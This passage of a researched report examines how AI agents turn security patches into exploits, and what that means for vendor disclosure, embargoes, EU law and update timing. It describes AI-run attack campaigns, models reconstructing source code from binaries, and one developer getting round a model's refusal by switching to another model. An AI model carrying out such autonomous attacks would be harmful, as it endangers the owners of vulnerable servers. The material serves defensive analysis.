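None of these studies gave the same agent the same flaws with and without source code, the most direct way to measure how much harder compilation makes exploitation. The closest comparison involves 41 flaws that also appear in ExploitGym, another set of exploit tests. Agents there exploited 18 of the 41, while the three agents working from binaries exploited nine between them, all among the same 18. But ExploitGym gave its agents a description of the flaw and an input that already crashed the program as well as source code, so source code accounts for only part of the difference.

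Shipping only compiled code still makes attacks more expensive, which matters most for attackers with small budgets or weaker models. With source code, Pu and colleagues spent an average of $4 on each Linux flaw, or about $7 per successful crash, compared with about $32 for the stripped programs and $120 for Windows. These figures are only a rough guide because the models and their prices differed. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, an evaluation by the security-testing company XBOW, also found Mythos Preview especially good at finding flaws when it had the source.

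For the strongest models, however, the remaining advantage of having source code seems small. Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 Firefox flaws with source code and eight of 21 Windows flaws without it. Its first crash took 12 minutes for Firefox and 31 for Windows. The targets were different, and Microsoft's symbols helped, but the extra 19 minutes was far less than the weeks that patching schedules assume.

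Models can also restore some of what the compiler removed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a stripped program and having it write plausible source code for all of it, search that code for flaws, and check its findings against the original binary. The model found previously unknown flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some in phone firmware that gave full control of the device. The researchers withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched. If these results are typical, keeping the source private gives limited protection against attackers finding flaws, even those that no patch has revealed.

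The more valuable protection now is that a closed-source vendor can keep a fix private until the update is ready. That protection ends on release day, when a capable agent may need only hours to build an attack.

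## Are attackers already doing this?

At least one group is already doing this. In November 2026 Google reported finding a system that compared web applications before and after a patch, wrote exploits for the flaws it found and launched them without human direction. In late August another attacker used AI agents to break into hundreds of print-management servers, starting four days after an emergency patch. It is harder to tell how common such attacks have become, because the available statistics depend on how well investigators detect attacks as well as how fast attackers work.

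### exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, disclosed the system under the name exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that its operator had left it on an exposed staging server, a machine used to prepare attacks. Several AI agents, using both leading commercial models and locally run ones, continually compared versions of popular web applications around each patch announcement. When they found a likely flaw, they drafted an exploit and ran it.

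Web applications suit this method better than browsers do. Many popular ones have public source code, and their flaws often don't involve memory corruption. The attacker can also reach a vulnerable site without waiting for somebody to open a malicious page.

The server also held stolen data that pointed to victims among French media, entertainment and education websites. Other files were scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and installing webshells, small programs that let an attacker run commands on a web server. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers. Google named no group or state. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google called the operators Russian-speaking because of comments in their code. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes one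 comment that describes the model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot".

The stolen data is good evidence of real break-ins, but weaker evidence for Otto's claim that AI ran each of them from start to finish. In the sentence he quotes, Google claims full automation only of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", so a person may have run the other scripts. The word "pilot" also suggests that the operator was still testing the system. None of the three journalists gives the time between a patch and a finished exploit, so exploit_agent can't be compared with the laboratory results.

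Still, this was new. Riley notes that two months earlier Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

Many more attackers use AI for other parts of an intrusion. Markovic describes several open-source frameworks built for organisations to test their own defences. These can find and exploit simple flaws, and change tactics when something fails. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against targets including banks, government bodies and healthcare organisations. These cases are evidence that attackers are automating intrusions, but not necessarily that they are building attacks from patches.

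### The PaperCut campaign

Universities, companies and governments use PaperCut NG and MF to manage their printers. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut released an emergency patch for two flaws that some attackers already knew about. Together, the flaws let an outsider run code on the server without logging in. Greig (2026) reports in *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* that the company had confirmed incidents at customers and had developed the fix with information from a university's security team. The flaws were therefore zero-days before the patch and N-days afterwards.

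Security researchers, including the firm Huntress, used language models to build working exploits within a day of the disclosure, according to Riley. The large campaign began four days after the disclosure.

The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) draws on investigations by the security firms GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, built a practice network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut to test an exploit, while compiling lists of targets from an internet-scanning service. Once the exploit worked, hundreds of AI agents attacked real servers. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and used publicly available hacking tools. They compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations, mainly in education, across 48 countries.

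The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on the first victim's server in just under four hours. When the main campaign started, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds. At one American high school, the agents went from first access to full control of the network in seven minutes. An organisation that planned to install the patch the following week would have been too late.

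The attacker's use of AI agents is well established. Hunt.io's *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* (2026) describes three directories that the attacker left open to the internet, with written instructions for the agents, exploit code, research notes and logs. It is less certain that the attacker used language models to develop the exploit. Riley says only that the campaign "is believed" to have done so. It is also not established that the attacker worked from the patch. Huntress and another firm, Rapid7, had documented the attack early on, and their descriptions would have been an easier starting point.

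The logs in those directories record 2,165 attempts but only five confirmed interactive sessions, in which the attacker could type commands on a victim's machine. An attacker can run code on a server without opening such a session, so this is consistent with the count of 440, but it suggests that the agents often failed or repeated themselves. They also had a second way into PaperCut, which exploited weak access settings instead of the two flaws, so the patch alone may not have protected every server. Blackpoint could not determine the attacker's ultimate goal, but the pattern resembled that of criminals who break in and leave the later stages to others.

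In other cases, the only evidence of AI is the style of the code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for a zero-day in a web-based administration tool. The signs included an invented severity score and textbook formatting. SiliconANGLE called this the first confirmed case, but Google Threat Intelligence Group was more cautious, describing an exploit "we believe was developed with AI". The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in their code probably interfered with that plan.

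### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

Individual cases can't show whether exploitation has become more common overall, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, gives broader figures. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in those eight months (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month).

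Google attributed the increase to the rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its own figures only partly support this. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, about 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. If these counts are part of the same totals, exploited N-days grew by a larger proportion, from just under three a month to just over five, but zero-days rose by a larger number, from eight to about 12.

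AI may have contributed to both increases. Google's researchers raised the possibility that attackers find it easier to have models analyse patches and advisories than to search for new flaws. Another explanation is that defenders are also using AI to find flaws, and each one they disclose gives attackers another N-day to choose from. Attackers could then exploit more flaws without working any faster. The new flaws may also be unusually useful to attackers. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws discovered by AI allow remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on the machine from elsewhere. That share may partly reflect what researchers ask the models to look for.

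Even so, attackers are known to have exploited very few of the disclosed flaws. More than 25,000 were disclosed in January, July and August alone, so the 141 exploited flaws are well under 1% of the eight-month total.

### Why the average time to exploit is a poor measure

Google-owned Mandiant has published an average time to exploitation for several years. The average had fallen to 44 days by early 2021, and Alamargot (2026) reports a later fall from 32 days to five. The security company Zafran also cites the five-day figure and Mandiant's finding that attackers first used 70% of the exploited flaws from 2023 as zero-days.

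This kind of average can be negative. If attackers first use a flaw eight days before its patch, it counts as minus eight days, and enough of these will outweigh the flaws that attackers first exploit after the patch. The following invented example has ten flaws, seven of them zero-days.

| | First use of the seven zero-days | First use of the three N-days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 days before the patch | 20 days after the patch | 0.4 days |
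| Attackers exploit patches faster | 8 days before | 6 days after | −3.8 days |
| Investigators trace the zero-days further back | 14 days before | 20 days after | −3.8 days |

The average falls by the same amount in the last two rows, although attackers became faster in only one of them. It would also fall if zero-days made up a larger share of the flaws. A negative average therefore means that early use of zero-days outweighs the delay for N-days, not that attackers typically build an exploit from a patch before the patch exists.

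Investigation can considerably change counts of zero-days and N-days. Citrix Bleed, for example, would have counted as an N-day if Mandiant had not found that attacks began before the patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly warns that its 2025 zero-day count covers only the exploitation it tracks and may change as researchers discover past incidents.

Exploitation also tends to look faster for recent flaws than it is. If somebody first exploits a 2026 flaw in 2028, an average calculated in 2027 will not include that long delay.

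AI can't have caused the whole decline either, because most of it happened before models could do this work. AI may well have sped up exploitation since then, but we can't tell by how much from Mandiant's average.

### From a working exploit to a successful attack

Two of the steps that the laboratory tests left out, finding targets and delivering the exploit, now seem fairly easy when the target is a server on the public internet. The PaperCut attacker got target lists from a scanning service and delivered the exploit by connecting to each server. Attacks on browsers and phones are harder to deliver because they usually need the victim to do something first. This fits the clearest cases so far, which involve web applications and an internet-facing print server. Customers who followed PaperCut's advice to take their servers off the public internet would have removed the easy delivery route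 even before installing the patch.

Avoiding detection is still a weakness of AI-driven attacks. Google's researchers say that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise found that agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. These traces help organisations that monitor their networks and can respond quickly. They would have helped the high school much less, because somebody would have had to notice and stop the attack within seven minutes.

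However, the known cases may make AI-run attacks look clumsier than they are. Investigators learned much of what they know about exploit_agent and the PaperCut campaign because the operators left servers open to the internet, and more careful attackers would be less likely to appear in these reports.

Many attempts also fail before they reach a victim. After the PHP project patched two flaws in its widely used web programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto. Defenders still had to check them. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless somebody has tested the code.

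### How to tell faster attacks from better detection

The most useful evidence would come from decoy servers that run the same software and monitoring for several years. Researchers could record how long after each patch the first working attack arrives. Because the monitoring would not change, better detection could not explain a shorter delay. Decoys would miss carefully targeted attacks, but they should catch mass campaigns like the one against PaperCut.

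Existing statistics would also be more informative if they listed N-days separately and covered the same period for every flaw, such as the 90 days after its patch. They should include flaws that nobody exploited, so that a rise in disclosures doesn't look like a rise in the risk per flaw. Researchers could also use current detection methods to search old network recordings, where organisations have kept them. If the researchers found many quick attacks that nobody noticed at the time, part of the apparent acceleration would come from better detection.

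None of this would show that AI caused the change. To show that, investigators need the attackers' own records of when an agent received a patch and when its exploit first worked. Such records sometimes survive, as they did on the exposed PaperCut server.

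## How should a vendor release a fix that reveals the flaw?

A vendor that delivers its own updates, as Mozilla does, should usually keep a fix private until the fixed version is ready, then publish both at once. This is harder for software such as PHP, which most people get through Linux distributions and hosting companies. They need advance notice to prepare their own packages, and any of them could leak the fix.

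### What each measure gains and costs

Private development removes the vendor half of the patch gap. Developers write and review the fix where outsiders can't read it, and publish the source code on release day. The main drawback is less testing. Firefox changes normally go through Nightly and Beta, and VanderMeulen (2026), in *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149*, describes Beta as the period for stabilising a version. But an attacker could compare two consecutive Nightly builds and look for the fix in the binaries. To stay secret, the fix has to skip the public test builds, which makes it more likely to break something.

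Holding back the test that comes with a fix is less disruptive but also protects users less. Claude Mythos Preview triggered most of the Firefox flaws without Mozilla's tests. Still, vendors have little reason to give attackers a ready-made crashing input before most users have updated. However, distributors who adapt the fix to an older version can't use the withheld test to check their work.

Vague advisories seem a worse trade-off. They barely hindered the strongest agent in the experiments on stripped programs, and they make it harder for administrators to decide which update to install first. Some advisories are already incomplete because CVE numbers, the public identifiers for flaws, arrive late. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone. He says GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but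 now takes three or four weeks, so he has to publish fixes without one.

A vendor can also release more often. In May 2026 Mozilla announced weekly dot releases, small updates between major versions. Meehan (2026) explains in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that finished fixes had been waiting weeks to ship. In March, Google had announced a two-week cycle for major Chrome versions, according to TechSpot, and Mozilla followed in September. Ament and colleagues note that both browsers now ship an update every week, counting the smaller ones.

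A weekly release schedule doesn't guarantee that a fix reaches users within a week. On Firefox's normal route through Beta, a change is public for 14 to 28 days before release. A fix can go into a weekly release sooner only if somebody copies it directly into the release version. Meehan says the criteria for doing this have not changed, and that release managers may skip a week.

Frequent releases also make work for people outside the development team. Mozilla gets about 30% more support questions in the first ten days after a typical release. On a two-week cycle, ten of every 14 days would fall in that busier period, although smaller releases may prompt fewer questions. Translators get less time for each set of help pages, and Mozilla acknowledges that volunteers could burn out.

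An unscheduled release is the quickest option when the fix is ready, but attackers can tell from the timing that the update is worth studying. Including the fix in a routine weekly update avoids that signal.

Ament and colleagues also advise vendors not to patch several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them. If Mozilla published the fixes for a page-handling flaw and a sandbox escape before releasing either, attackers could get the whole chain from the repository. If it released the first fix before publishing the second, users who had updated would be safe from that combination.

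However, splitting the fixes would leave the second flaw unpatched for longer, and somebody else might find it. Splitting also fails if the attacker can supply the missing part, as GLM 5.3 did in Epoch's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions. It is pointless when attackers already know about both flaws, as they did before PaperCut's emergency patch.

### The same fix on three schedules

The Firefox fix described earlier became public on about 6 February 2026 and reached users on 24 February. Mozilla could instead have included it in a weekly release on Tuesday 10 February, or kept it private until that release. The table shows how long a working exploit would have existed before users could get the fix in each case. The exploit times come from Anthropic's and Epoch's Firefox experiments, and the one-hour figure applies only to the standalone engine.

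| | Exploit ready after 1 hour | After 12 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public on 6 February, released on 24 February | 17 days 23 hours | 17 days 12 hours | 16 days |
| Public on 6 February, released on 10 February | 3 days 23 hours | 3 days 12 hours | 2 days |
| Private until release on 10 February | None | None | None |

With the 18-day gap, an attacker who builds an exploit in one hour instead of 48 gains less than two extra days to use it. Moving the release to 10 February takes 14 days away from both the faster and the slower attacker. Even with weekly releases, a 48-hour exploit will be ready before the release in five cases out of seven, if fixes become public at random times during the week and go into the next release.

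If the fix is developed privately, the attacker can't start from the patch until 10 February. A user who installs the update exactly one day later is exposed for 23 hours if the exploit takes one hour to write, for 12 hours if it takes 12, and not at all if it takes 48. On the public weekly schedule, the same user is exposed for between three and five days.

The last row assumes that nobody finds the flaw independently and that no hint of it gets out. Both assumptions are getting weaker.

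### cohttp: an exploit from a hint

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the OCaml programming language. He is the developer Schneier quoted on finding an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. OCaml Security Advisories' *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the private report of a flaw in cohttp to 11 August 2026. A web address can contain a slash written as a code. The library decoded such characters only after checking that the address stayed inside the shared folder, so an attacker could use them to get past the check and read other files on the server.

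Before fixing the flaw, Madhavapeddy told an AI agent only to look at how the library handled paths. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent found several related problems and built a working exploit against a local server in under a minute. This kind of attack is much simpler than one on a browser, because a single request can be enough and the attacker doesn't have to corrupt memory. When Claude Fable refused to help with this work, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

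On 14 August he opened a public pull request, a proposed change that others can review, because he wanted more people to check the fix. About ten minutes later, his website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of encoded path, and he concluded that automated tools were monitoring public repositories. He may be right, but scanners try this old technique on web servers all the time, and neither Willison nor Cornelißen compares these requests with the site's usual traffic. The one-minute exploit is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on who sent the requests or why.

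The fixed version, 6.3.0, came out on 20 August. Cornelißen says users waited two weeks for it, but by the official dates the wait was six days. The review done in that time was useful. The announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, names three reviewers and describes related changes to another file server, as well as a new function that helps developers check paths safely. But the reviewers could probably have done the same work in a private repository, with the source published only on 20 August.

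Keeping the fix private would not have helped everyone. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) dates the flaw's CVE entry to 29 August, nine days after the release. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the cohttp packages in all current Debian versions as vulnerable after that, so users who relied on them waited much longer than the six days that privacy could have removed.

### Can models spot a quiet fix?

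*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) explains that when Linux developers publish a quiet fix, they describe the danger to a closed list of security engineers and repair the flaw in public as if it were an ordinary bug.

Hyunwoo Kim followed this procedure in spring 2026 after noticing that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. Someone else saw his change, understood what it fixed and said so publicly. That ended the embargo, the agreement to keep the details secret until a set time. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, had independently reported the flaw nine hours after Kim.

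jefftk then gave Kim's change to three AI models. With the full commit, all three recognised a security fix. With only the changed lines, Gemini 3.1 Pro was sure, ChatGPT 5.5 thought it probable, and Claude Opus 4.7 thought it probably wasn't one. As jefftk says, this was a single run of each model with no ordinary changes for comparison.

*From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, which drew on about 12,000 security fixes and 23,000 other changes from 313 open-source projects. In the version closest to a quiet fix, six models saw only the changed code. When GPT-4o called a change a security fix, it was right 86% of the time. Judging from its scores, it caught only about 53% of the security fixes. It wrongly flagged 21% of the other changes. Agents that could request more information raised fewer false alarms, but GPT-4o as an agent caught only about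 41% of the fixes. A third version gave the models CVE numbers, which an attacker wouldn't have for an unannounced fix.

These results look poor, and the 86% would fall sharply in a real repository, where security fixes are rarer. If 10 of the Linux kernel's 200 daily commits repaired security flaws, GPT-4o would flag about 44 commits, and only about five of them would be security fixes.

That may be good enough for an attacker, however. Pu and colleagues spent an average of about $4 trying to trigger each Linux flaw. At that price, an attacker could try all 44 flagged commits for less than $200 a day. Trying all 200 would cost about $800 and avoid missing any flaws through poor sorting. Agents might spend longer on harmless commits before giving up, but an attacker doesn't need an accurate detector if failed attempts are this cheap. The 2025 comparison also used old models. In Epoch's experiment,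 GLM 5.3 picked out useful Firefox fixes without help.

A quiet fix may also leave administrators unaware of the danger even when attackers know about the flaw. Han and colleagues describe a flaw whose fix was public in May 2023 but whose CVE entry appeared only in November 2024. Most users had not installed the fix, and attackers widely exploited the flaw to plant webshells.

### PHP: an embargo under pressure

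The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested the opposite approach, in which a large group privately shares details of a flaw until everyone can release the fix together. About 70% of websites use PHP, and two flaws let an outsider run code on some of their servers without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of the flaws meant that a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP later treated as valid.

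An audit pointed to this flaw in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, partly because each option might break other software. Nobody then knew how to turn the flaw into an attack, but AI changed that in 2026. The security company Wiz used its own tools and two AI models to find an attack. Another firm, Calif, built one during an audit that Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, traces to an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software.

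The main events were these:

- 24 August: Wiz reported the flaws, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces.
- 21 September: PHP acknowledged the report and began developing a coordinated fix.
- 16 October: one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard says it found the same problem that night with its own tools and a basic prompt to an AI model.
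- 17 October: Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
- 20 October: a forum user published the CVE numbers and said which versions of PHP were affected.
- 21 October, 07:41 UTC: Chainguard released fixed builds.
- 21 October, 14:00 UTC: the scheduled time for everyone else.

PHP took nearly half of the 58 days between Wiz's report and the release to acknowledge the report. A faster response would have shortened the embargo without reducing the time to develop and package the fix.

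Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, gives both sides of the dispute over the early builds. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other security companies had confirmed that exploits were in use. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, said the companies had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaws. Amazon's record doesn't settle this, because an attempt can fail. It does suggest that somebody outside the group had heard about the flaw or found it before the public leak.

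Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong to release its builds early, because somebody is always probing and the coordinated release was only about six hours away. The early builds also let attackers compare fixed and unfixed copies of PHP while other distributors were still preparing their packages, and six hours can be enough for a capable agent to find the flaw that way. But if Chainguard could find the flaw overnight from a hint, attackers might have done the same after the forum post. By then the embargo protected users much less than it had in September.

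*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. But the participants disagreed about what counted as exploitation. Barnes says the leak brought the release forward by a day, while Poireault reports that the release was already scheduled for 21 October. A group like this needs to agree beforehand on what evidence will end an embargo and who will decide. It also needs finished packages early enough to publish at short notice.

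Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass attack attempts began shortly after the release, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says that a wave of mass website hacks was largely averted. The embargo probably helped by giving distributors time to prepare. Governments had also issued urgent warnings, and organisations took hundreds of websites offline, so it isn't clear how much the embargo contributed.

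### How many people should know?

Adermann says close to 100 vendors were working to the PHP embargo. Even if each organisation is very reliable, a group that size would probably struggle to keep a secret. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with ten organisations and 39% with 100. The 0.5% is invented, but the calculation shows why adding another small distributor can bring more risk than benefit.

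Telling no distributors in advance would also be a poor choice for PHP, because they would all start packaging the fix just as attackers started reading it. A reasonable compromise is to give the largest distributors a finished, tested fix a few days before release. Small distributors would start later, leaving their users exposed for longer. jefftk also argues for very short embargoes, because rediscovery is now quick and a long embargo can make the work seem less urgent than it is.

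Even short embargoes take too much work to use for every flaw. Lorenc says Chainguard handles hundreds of disclosures a day. Craig-Wood's rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About 75% of those contained something worth examining. Projects receiving this many reports should probably reserve coordinated releases for severe flaws in widely used software. For other flaws, a few trusted people can review the fix in private before the project publishes it with the release.

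### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

EU law now constrains some of these decisions for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws, including those in products already on the market. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

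The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Failed probing of the kind Adermann described probably wouldn't qualify. Embargo groups could adopt the same test. The duty applies even when no fix exists, so more people will learn of some unpatched flaws. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay passing the details to its counterparts in other countries to limit that risk.

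From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to repair flaws without delay and generally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, they will also have to deliver these updates separately from new features, so a security fix needn't wait for the next feature release.

The Act also requires the manufacturer to publish information about the flaw once an update that repairs it is available. In justified cases, the manufacturer may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in somebody else's component must report it to the component's maintainer. This should help open-source projects, although it may also bring them more reports.

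## How fast should an update be installed if it might itself be harmful?

If a flaw lets strangers take control of a server over the internet, the server's owner should usually install the fix at once. An update that repairs no security flaw can usually wait a few days. Most updates fall between these cases, and how soon to install them depends on two opposing risks. Attackers can use a fix to build an attack, sometimes within hours, and any machine that hasn't installed it remains exposed. But installing an update immediately may bring in a broken release or a malicious one, such as the tampered version of the coding assistant Cline that an attacker published in 2026.

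### Staged rollout, restarts and rollback

In a staged rollout, an organisation offers an update to a few machines first and moves on to larger groups if those keep working. Administrators call these groups rings. The first ring usually consists of test machines, so a crash there gives warning before the update reaches everyone.

On the Windows Autopatch timetable that Xiao and colleagues use, an update reaches 90% of devices by day seven, and a restart is forced on day 11. If an attacker has an exploit on day one, a device that restarts only when forced to is exposed for ten days.

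Organisations can choose their own timetable, but under the presets in Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch groups policies*, the test ring gets a security update on the day of release and the other four rings get it one, five, nine and ten days later. Each of those four then has a deadline of two to five days for installing it, so the slowest machines could run the old code for about two weeks. The test ring would probably have had the update before Claude Mythos Preview finished its Windows exploits, but most machines could easily still have been without it.

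Windows normally keeps running the old code until the machine restarts. Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, says that organisations typically allow three to five days before forcing a restart. Hotpatching avoids this delay by changing the code in memory while the system runs, so Microsoft made it the default for eligible Autopatch devices from May 2026. Four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each told Microsoft that they now updated 90% of their machines in half the time. Microsoft chose this small sample, but a gain of this size is plausible if restarts caused much of the delay.

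Hotpatching doesn't shorten the wait between rings, because Autopatch still follows the organisation's deferral settings. On Xiao and colleagues' timetable, it could save the four days between day seven and day 11, but not the first seven days. The baseline updates released in some months still need a restart.

Microsoft can pause an update that causes trouble, but the pause can take up to eight hours to reach devices, according to its *Windows quality updates*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft flips Windows Autopatch to default hotpatch security updates* notes that administrators can also roll an update back, restoring the previous version. Rolling back a security update also restores the flaw, at a time when attackers can already study the fix. A rollback may be impossible if the machine no longer starts.

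### What broken updates have cost

The main problem in the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was that machines would not start. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new attack methods. One of these files used 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

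CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Many crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Some customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind on the Falcon program itself, but that setting didn't cover these files, which went to everyone at once.

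A very short staged rollout would have prevented most of the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited two hours, it would probably have crashed only about 85,000. Delaying a release by hours can catch this kind of failure without giving attackers the extra week that many patching schedules allow.

In November 2026 a series of outages led many people to ask whether the rush to patch flaws found by AI was breaking things. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that the organisations gave:

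| Date | Service | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | A server upgrade failed because of a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun deploying in the summer |
| 13 November | US air traffic, grounded for over four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
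| 17 November | Apple's App Store and Apple Music | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patches |

Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to security patching. The agency had been patching the PHP flaws disclosed in October, and the director, Jay Clayton, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected afterwards. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days. Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for, but said that AI had not caused the outage. The US government found no sign that the outages were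 connected or that attackers had caused them.

These outages are weak evidence against installing updates quickly. The NSA's network failed nearly four weeks after PHP released its fixes, so waiting a week or two would not have prevented the failure. Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for months while the fix was in use. Waiting only helps if somebody finds the problem in the meantime, and both problems seem to have appeared only under particular conditions. Testing the update on a copy of the real system, including a full restart, would probably have helped the NSA more than a longer delay.

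### Cooldowns for packages

Developers who build on other people's packages face a different risk from staff who manage Windows machines. A malicious new version can enter their software within minutes because automated tools fetch the newest versions. In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up his credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together the packages had more than two billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says the malicious versions were available for about two hours.

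A cooldown is a rule against installing a new package version until it has been public for a set time. The package manager looks up when each version was published, ignores any that are too new and picks the latest of the rest. Tools that propose updates to developers had cooldowns first. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, dates one implementation to 2019. According to Willison (2026), the package managers pnpm and Yarn added cooldowns in September 2025, pip in January 2026 and npm in February. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default.

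How much protection a cooldown gives depends on which tool applies it. Dependabot only delays the proposal to update, so a developer who installs a package by hand can still get a version published a minute ago. A package manager can apply the cooldown to every package it installs, including those that other packages depend on.

A three-day cooldown, or wait before installing a new release, would have blocked most of the well-known malicious releases. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and says a cooldown could have blocked most of them. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* reports that researchers discovered the malicious versions of Axios, a popular npm package, about three hours after release, and that the packages in another attack, s1ngularity, were available for about four hours. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026)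 also says most malicious versions disappear within hours or days, and recommends waiting a week.

These cases can't give a reliable percentage because nobody can count undetected malicious releases. Widely reported incidents also tend to involve popular packages, which more people examine. A tampered version of an obscure package might go undetected for much longer.

Some attacks get past a cooldown. GitHub mentions dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer and compromised build systems. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider distinguishes a March 2026 attack on Trivy, a security scanner, from the Axios case. The attackers overwrote existing version labels, so a tool that went by the age of the label would not have detected the change.

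A common objection is that if everyone waits three days to install an update, nobody will discover malware in it until day three. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes the related point that cooldowns rely on somebody else eventually noticing the problem. The usual reply is that security companies automatically scan new versions as they appear, looking for suspicious changes such as a new script that runs during installation. Sonatype itself sells a service that inspects new releases, which lends some support to this reply.

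Delaying an update gives scanners time to catch malware they can recognise, even if no one installs it early. Scanners are less likely to catch code that does harm only in certain places, such as a particular company's build system, where the first person to notice may be a victim. Scanning also doesn't cover ordinary bugs, which people mostly find by using the software. Some users will always install early, and others will wait for different lengths of time, so it is unlikely that problems would go unnoticed because everyone was waiting. But longer waits for everyone would probably bring diminishing benefits.

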